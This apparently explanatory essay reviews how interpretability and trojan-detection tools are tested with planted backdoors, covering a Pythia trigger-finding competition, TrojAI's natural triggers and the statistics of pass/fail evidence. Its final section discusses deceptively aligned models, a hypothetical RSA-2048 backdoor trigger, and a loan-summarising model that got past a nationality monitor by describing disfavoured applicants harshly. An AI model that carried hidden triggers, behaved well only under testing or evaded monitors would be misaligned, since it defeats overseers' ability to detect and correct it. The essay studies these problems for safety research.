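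*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the task. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia, an openly available language model, to contain 1,000 trojans, with ten different triggers for each of 100 harmful target texts. Entrants received all the target texts but the triggers for only 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The organisers scored each entry in two ways.

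- Recall measured how closely the guesses matched the planted triggers. For each planted trigger, it took the guess with the most similar wording, and then averaged these similarities.
- The reverse-engineered attack success rate measured how closely the model's output matched the target text when it received a guess as input.

Recall and output scores each ran from 0 to 1, and entrants were ranked by the average of the two. An entrant whose guesses made the model produce every target text word for word, but shared no wording with the planted triggers, would get 1 for the outputs and 0 for recall, for a final score of 0.5.

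Maloyan and colleagues report that it was much easier to score well on producing the wanted outputs than on recall of the planted triggers. The best entries had a recall of about 0.16, roughly what an entrant could get by submitting random sentences similar to the known triggers. Most of the methods they describe use gradients to change an input token by token until the model produces the wanted text. Such a search stops at any input that works, whether or not it is the planted one.

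A guess that gets no credit for recall may still be a true finding about the model. If a string of words makes the model produce a harmful command, a user or attacker could run into it, even if the organisers didn't plant it. The organisers' list includes everything they planted, but not everything that produces the target text. The unintended fault in AuditBench's first models was also missing from the answer key.

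On the other hand, a working input may have nothing to do with the trojans. A strong enough search can often force a language model to produce a given text, even if nobody has tampered with the model. To check, one can try the input on the original Pythia. If the original also produces the harmful text, the input reveals a general weakness, and if it doesn't, the input probably works because of the planting, even though nobody chose it as a trigger. Maloyan and colleagues suggest using differences between the two models to steer the search towards the intended triggers. They also note that a search for one target's trigger finished much faster when it started from a planted trigger for another target, which suggests that planted triggers have something in common.

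Recall is therefore the right measure in the competition for someone who wants to know what an attacker did to the model, but the success rate is more useful for someone who wants to know what the model might do, because the planted list covers only part of that.

### Natural triggers in the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI researchers faced the same problem in networks that were supposed to be clean. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), states in its executive summary that models often develop vulnerabilities on their own by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. It calls these "natural trojans" and warns that an attacker could exploit them.

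The evidence in the report is more mixed. In each of the first 12 rounds of the programme, researchers looked for clean models that at least half of the competing teams had wrongly classified as trojaned. These made up 4 to 14 percent of the clean models in nine rounds and at most 3 percent in the other three. The detectors might have reacted to natural triggers, in which case the false alarms were correct in a sense. These misclassified models had often undergone more adversarial training, which is training on deliberately distorted inputs, and in some rounds many came from the same dataset. But these patterns did not hold in every round, and the researchers could not establish whether the models contained natural triggers.

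Another experiment examined natural shortcuts directly, using a network that classifies satellite images by type of facility. The researchers compared the network's error rates on images of the same class taken under different conditions. If the error rate is *p* among *n* images taken at certain hours and *p*′ among *n*′ images taken at other times, and *p*\* is the rate for both groups together, their measure is

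*z* = (*p* − *p*′) / √[*p*\*(1 − *p*\*)(1/*n* + 1/*n*′)].

A value far from 0 means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For military facilities, the value for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning was −14.3. The researchers tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result, but that alone would be very unlikely to produce a value this far from 0. It is less certain that the hour itself matters, because the analysis assumes that the hour is independent of other conditions, and images from one region might all have been taken at about the same time.

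The closest comparison between natural and planted triggers used networks that classify traffic signs. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers optimised small patches, similar in form to the planted triggers, to make both clean and trojaned networks misread signs. Some of the patches found on trojaned networks were rediscoveries of the planted triggers. Among the patches that worked more than 80 percent of the time on signs for which a trigger existed, 73 percent produced the same wrong label as the planted trigger.

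When the researchers excluded the rediscoveries, the remaining patches worked about equally well on clean and trojaned networks. Small patches on the signs most resembled the planted triggers, but they appear never to have succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, while the planted triggers nearly always worked. The researchers concluded that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, and that natural weaknesses had not distorted the programme's scores.

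This is the clearest evidence that planted triggers can be stronger than anything a clean network learns by accident, but the gap is partly due to the programme's experimenters designing their triggers to be almost perfectly reliable. The fork trojan in the image-classifier benchmark worked on fewer than a third of new images, so a planted trigger can also be less reliable than many weaknesses that arise from ordinary training.

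## What passing or failing such a test shows

When a tool finds a planted trigger, the experimenters learn nothing new about the model, because they put the trigger there. The test is useful only if it helps predict how well the tool will work on a model whose faults or mechanisms nobody knows. That prediction depends on whether planted items are easier or harder to find than unknown ones.

### The reasoning behind each result

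Someone who trusts a tool because it passed is reasoning roughly as follows.

1. The tool found the planted item.
2. Unknown items resemble the planted one in the respects the tool relies on.
3. The tool will therefore find unknown items.

Someone who rejects a tool because it failed needs a different assumption.

1. The tool missed the planted item.
2. The planted item was easier for this tool to find than unknown items are.
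3. The tool will therefore miss unknown items too.

A test score may not reflect how well a tool works. Survey respondents picked the right texture from TABOR's output even though it was noise. In AuditBench, the agent often left a tool unused, so a low score may reflect the agent's behavior rather than the tool's quality.

The comparison between planted and unknown items is harder to check, and it can differ between two tools in the same test. The table lists some things a tool might rely on and which result each could make misleading.

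| What the tool relies on | In the test model | In a model of real interest | Misleading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean copy for comparison | Usually available | Often unavailable | Pass |
| Variables stored along single axes | Always, if compiled by Tracr | Rarely | Pass |
| Traces of narrow fine-tuning | Often strong | Faint or absent | Pass |
| More features than dimensions | Absent in most of InterpBench's models | Probably present | Failure |
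| Gradients of a normal size | Unusually small in InterpBench's models | Probably present | Failure |

There is also a tradeoff between how much a pass shows and how much a failure shows. If experimenters make the planted item very easy to find, a failure is stronger evidence against the tool, but a pass is weaker evidence that the tool can handle harder cases. Making the item very hard to find has the opposite effect.

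### Is a compiled model a minimum bar?

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". They point out that compiled models, besides being simple, are more likely than learned ones to fit existing ways of thinking about transformers. Tracr can compile only what a person or a language model has already written as a program, while a trained network may use a kind of mechanism nobody has thought of.

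They also caution that some methods might rely on features that real models have and compiled models lack. Such a method could fail on a compiled model and still work on a language model, so passing the test isn't a minimum bar for that method.

Gupta and colleagues make the stronger claim that a tool which fails on InterpBench won't give faithful results on large language models. They call the benchmark a worst case, but their claim is plausible only if the benchmark is an easy case. They also warn that results on such small models may not represent results on larger ones. This warning is consistent with their claim if it applies only to tools that pass.

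InterpBench does not test sparse autoencoders because its models have too few features. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a tool that fails on the benchmark will be useless on a language model, since a sparse autoencoder could fail on InterpBench and still be useful on a language model. Whether failure counts against a tool therefore has to be argued separately for each tool.

Casper and colleagues are the most cautious. They describe their trojan test as one way of gaining evidence about a tool's usefulness, and say it is unclear how far failure should count as strong evidence that a tool isn't valuable. This is partly because their three types of trojan don't cover every feature that could cause a failure, and the results may depend on details of a survey with only 12 trojans. They also note that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs, but that would make failing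 the test stronger evidence against a tool.

Denain and Steinhardt, who compared faulty image classifiers with normal ones, came closer to Gupta and colleagues' view.

| | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues | The tool meets a minimum standard | Possibly little, if the tool needs features that compiled models lack |
| Gupta and colleagues | The result may not carry over to larger models | The tool won't be faithful on advanced language models |
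| Casper and colleagues | Some evidence that the tool is useful | Unclear |
| Denain and Steinhardt | Little | Strong evidence that the tool isn't sensitive enough |

No one in this table thinks a pass is sufficient. They disagree about failure partly because they draw different conclusions from it, since a tool could be "not sensitive enough to detect this kind of fault" and still be valuable. Lindner and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues disagree more directly, because both address whether a method that fails on a small artificial transformer could work on a large real one. InterpBench's learned weights make the problem that worries Lindner and colleagues less likely, but the small gradients are a new form of the same problem.

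### How far a result should move an estimate

A calculation with invented numbers makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose 30 of 100 tools are capable, meaning that they would find unknown faults in real models. Suppose also that a capable tool has a 90 percent chance of passing a test with planted faults, and an incapable one has a 50 percent chance.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
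| Capable | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Incapable | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Before the test, a given tool has a 30 percent chance of being capable. Of the 62 tools that pass, 27 are capable, so a pass raises that chance to about 44 percent. Of the 38 that fail, 3 are capable, so a failure lowers it to about 8 percent. A tool that passes is still more likely to be incapable than capable, and one that fails is probably not worth much more effort.

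In general, if the estimate before the test is *c*, capable tools pass with probability *a*, and incapable ones pass with probability *b*, the estimates afterwards are

after a pass: *ca* / [*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*]

after a failure: *c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)].

The next table keeps the starting estimate at 30 percent and varies the pass rates.

| Capable tools that pass | Incapable tools that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
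|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 46% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 60% | 50% | 34% | 26% |
| 40% | 50% | 26% | 34% |
| 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |

Gupta and colleagues' claim corresponds to the top row, in which capable tools never fail. Lindner and colleagues' caveat corresponds to the third row or, in an extreme case, the fourth. If capable tools pass only 60 percent of the time because the test model lacks something that many of them need, a failure leaves the estimate at 26 percent, and the test was barely worth running. If capable tools pass less often than incapable ones, a failure is weak evidence that the tool is capable.

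The bottom row describes a test that incapable tools rarely pass. The competition with four secret trojans was probably closer to this than the multiple-choice surveys were, because entrants had to name triggers such as a potted plant without eight options to choose from.

Nobody knows the true pass rates, because measuring them would require knowing which tools can find unknown faults in real models, which is what the tests are meant to predict. Capability also varies with the kind of fault, so a tool may be good at finding odd objects in photographs but hopeless with textures. Still, the calculation shows that the disagreement about failure depends on how often a good tool would fail for reasons peculiar to the test.

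It also gives a reason to use several different tests. With the original pass rates, two independent failures would lower the estimate to about 2 percent. But if both test models share the same peculiarity, the second failure may add almost no evidence, leaving the estimate near 8 percent. InterpBench's models all come from one training method, so a tool that fails on all 16 of the main ones hasn't necessarily failed 16 independent tests. Casper and colleagues argue, for more general reasons, that interpretability tools shouldn't have a single benchmark.

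### When more than one description is correct

A tool can also fail because the examiner marks a correct answer as wrong. The compiled model `frac_prevs` stores 1 for each "x" and 0 for every other token, then averages these numbers. One tool might report that the model marks each "x" and computes their share. Another might report that the model marks every other token with 0 and subtracts their share from 1. Both describe the same numbers, and no experiment on the model could show that only one is right. An examiner who accepted only the wording of the source program would reject the second.

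A third tool might report that the model counts the "x" tokens and divides by the number of tokens so far. This description predicts the right output for every input, but it is wrong about the mechanism because no component stores the count. An examiner therefore needs a way to accept harmless variations without accepting every description that predicts the right outputs.

Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that one algorithm can correspond to many circuits and one circuit to many algorithms. Sun and Toneva, who cite this result, propose that two descriptions, which they call interpretations, are equivalent when every network that fits one also fits the other.

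Their measure of whether two networks work the same way is based on this standard. They tested the measure on the 600 networks that check lists of numbers. They compare two networks, A and B, as follows.

1. Make several versions of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation the same.
2. Take two versions of A and one of B. Score 1 if the second version of A is at least as similar internally to the first as the version of B is, and 0 otherwise.
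3. Do the same with the roles of A and B exchanged.
4. Repeat for *n* rounds and add up the scores to get *s*.

The measure is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|. If A and B work the same way, a version of A is equally likely to be closer to a version of B or to another version of A. Each comparison then scores 1 about half the time, so *s*/*n* is about 1 and the measure is close to 1. If A and B work differently, versions of A always resemble each other more than they resemble versions of B, and the same holds for versions of B, so *s*/*n* is 2 and the measure is 0.

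Sun and Toneva also tested the measure on language models that complete sentences with an indirect object. Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one circuit for this task and that the Pythia models use another. The measure averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with the earlier findings. This is weaker evidence than the test on the 600 networks because nobody built these circuits into the models, and the earlier researchers may have misidentified them.

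Applying the standard still takes judgement, because equivalence depends on how much detail the examiner asks for. The four list-checking programs that sort the numbers don't all use the same method, and some sort in ascending order while others sort in descending order. A tool that reports "the network sorts the list and then checks it" is right about all four at a coarse level of detail but doesn't distinguish between them at a finer one. Sun and Toneva always tie an interpretation to a chosen level of detail, because they found that defining equivalence without one has absurd consequences. An examiner should choose the level before seeing the tool's answer.

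A network can match a proposed algorithm in tests without implementing it. This problem affects the answer keys used to judge interpretability tools as well as the tools' own explanations, since InterpBench's labels depend on how well the trained models match their intended circuits.

A description of a network can also be tested without already knowing how the network works. Researchers replace part of the network with code that does what the description says, then check whether the network still works. Lindner and colleagues mention that when researchers did this with the transformer that learned modular addition, the replacement could even improve its performance. They consider this strong evidence for the explanation, and suggest that compiled components could help with such replacements in larger models.

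### Tuning a tool to the test

The opposite error is to pass a tool that works only on the test. Casper and colleagues quote a saying that benchmarks shape a field "for better or for worse", and one way they do so is by leading developers to adjust their tools until the score improves. Gupta and colleagues criticise Tracr's models for this reason. Most of the weights and activations in those models are zero, so a tool tuned to them may work poorly on a trained network.

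The effect can be large even if no single adjustment is unreasonable. Suppose a developer tries three versions of a tool on the test and reports only the best. With the earlier pass rates, and assuming that the versions pass or fail independently, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.1³ = 99.9 percent for a capable tool

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent for an incapable one.

A reported pass now raises the estimate from 30 percent to 33 percent, rather than 44. Different versions of one tool usually succeed and fail together, so the true figure would be between 33 and 44 percent. An outsider can't calculate it without knowing how many versions the developer tried.

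But tuning makes failure more informative. If all three versions fail, the estimate falls to about 0.3 percent on the same assumptions. The style trojans in the 2024 competition are a real example. Entrants had months to adjust their methods to the known triggers, and survey participants still couldn't identify the trojans. This is much stronger evidence of a real difficulty than the original failure.

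Keeping test items secret, as with the four undisclosed trojans, protects against some tuning, but not against tuning to patterns that all the items share, such as an experimenter's preference for kitchen objects or traces that a training method always leaves.

### Does deception resemble a trojan?

Some researchers hope that interpretability tools will eventually detect deception, in which an AI system behaves well during testing in order to misbehave later. There is no agreed collection of deceptive systems to test tools on, so a model with a trojan is a tempting substitute. Researchers disagree about whether a tool that succeeds on trojans would also succeed on deception.

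Casper thinks trojans and scheming systems pose technically very similar problems. In his interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP (2023), he argued that the important point for an engineer is that the inputs that bring out the bad behaviour are hard to find during testing, which is true in both cases, and that it matters little whether the system actively hides its faults.

Casper's example, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is a system that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that it is extremely hard to factor. Testers can't produce the trigger, so ordinary testing won't reveal the fault. But the system must contain some mechanism that recognises the factors, perhaps even a single neuron, and someone who can look inside might find it. Casper also suggests activating such a mechanism during training, so that the model behaves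 as if it had seen the trigger, and then training it not to misbehave.

The example supports the analogy, but it also shows a limit of the existing trojan tests. An optimiser can approach a picture of a fork by making many small changes to an image. No similar method is known for finding the factors of RSA-2048, so a tool could draw all 12 image triggers perfectly and still have no chance of producing those factors.

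Readers who replied to Casper's posts about the analogy raised several further differences.

- In a trojan test, the tool usually receives the wrong label to investigate. For deception, nobody knows in advance what the bad behaviour will look like.
- Data poisoning can leave features with unusual statistics, which some trojan detectors look for. Deception would presumably come from the system's normal reasoning and might leave no such mark.
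- A trojan switches on at once. A deceptive system might instead be helpful whenever that makes a good impression and harmful whenever it doesn't, without any sudden change.
- A sudden change isn't necessarily deceptive. A system that learned of an asteroid heading for Earth should change its behaviour.

Casper largely accepted these points, particularly that gradual deception differs from the trojans people had studied. He saw the question of what bad behaviour looks like as separate from finding its cause. He answered the asteroid example by saying that his definition covers only behaviour people don't want. Filan had similarly said in the interview that almost any output would be right in some situation, so finding an unusual trigger isn't enough, and someone also has to judge whether the response to it is justified.

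The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* uses the comparison for theoretical work, and acknowledges that its conclusions are limited by the strength of the analogy. A talk of the same name explains that backdoored and deceptively aligned models both closely resemble the intended model on ordinary inputs, and that assuming an adversary who picks a secret trigger makes the problem a worst case. This reverses the usual worry that planted faults are too easy, because a clever adversary would choose the trigger that is hardest to find, which the experimenters who planted a smiley emoji were not trying to do. A method that defeated every such adversary should therefore cope with accidental faults of the same kind.

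Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether a model with a planted trigger is deceptive in the relevant sense. They adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by how it looks, an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, and a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Only the poker player's behaviour is strategic deception, the kind they want a detector to find.

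By this standard, a language model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. It has learned a response to a name, and there is little reason to think it is trying to make Alice believe anything.

More complicated behaviour can be just as ambiguous. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may only have acquired a habit of describing some people harshly. Because the training was so narrow, they expect the second, simpler explanation to be right, but they say confirming this would take further investigation.

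One way to investigate is to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the whining suggests a habit. The same approach works with language models, since experimenters can rewrite a prompt as often as they like, but they must establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues think that fine-tuned test models are promising but do little to help determine belief and motive.

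Experimenters who plant a behaviour therefore know what the model does, but not whether it does so strategically. A detector that passes the test may have learned to recognise reflexes and could miss a system that plans. A detector that fails may respond only to planning, since, as Smith and colleagues point out, even a perfect detector of strategic deception might not react to a reflex.
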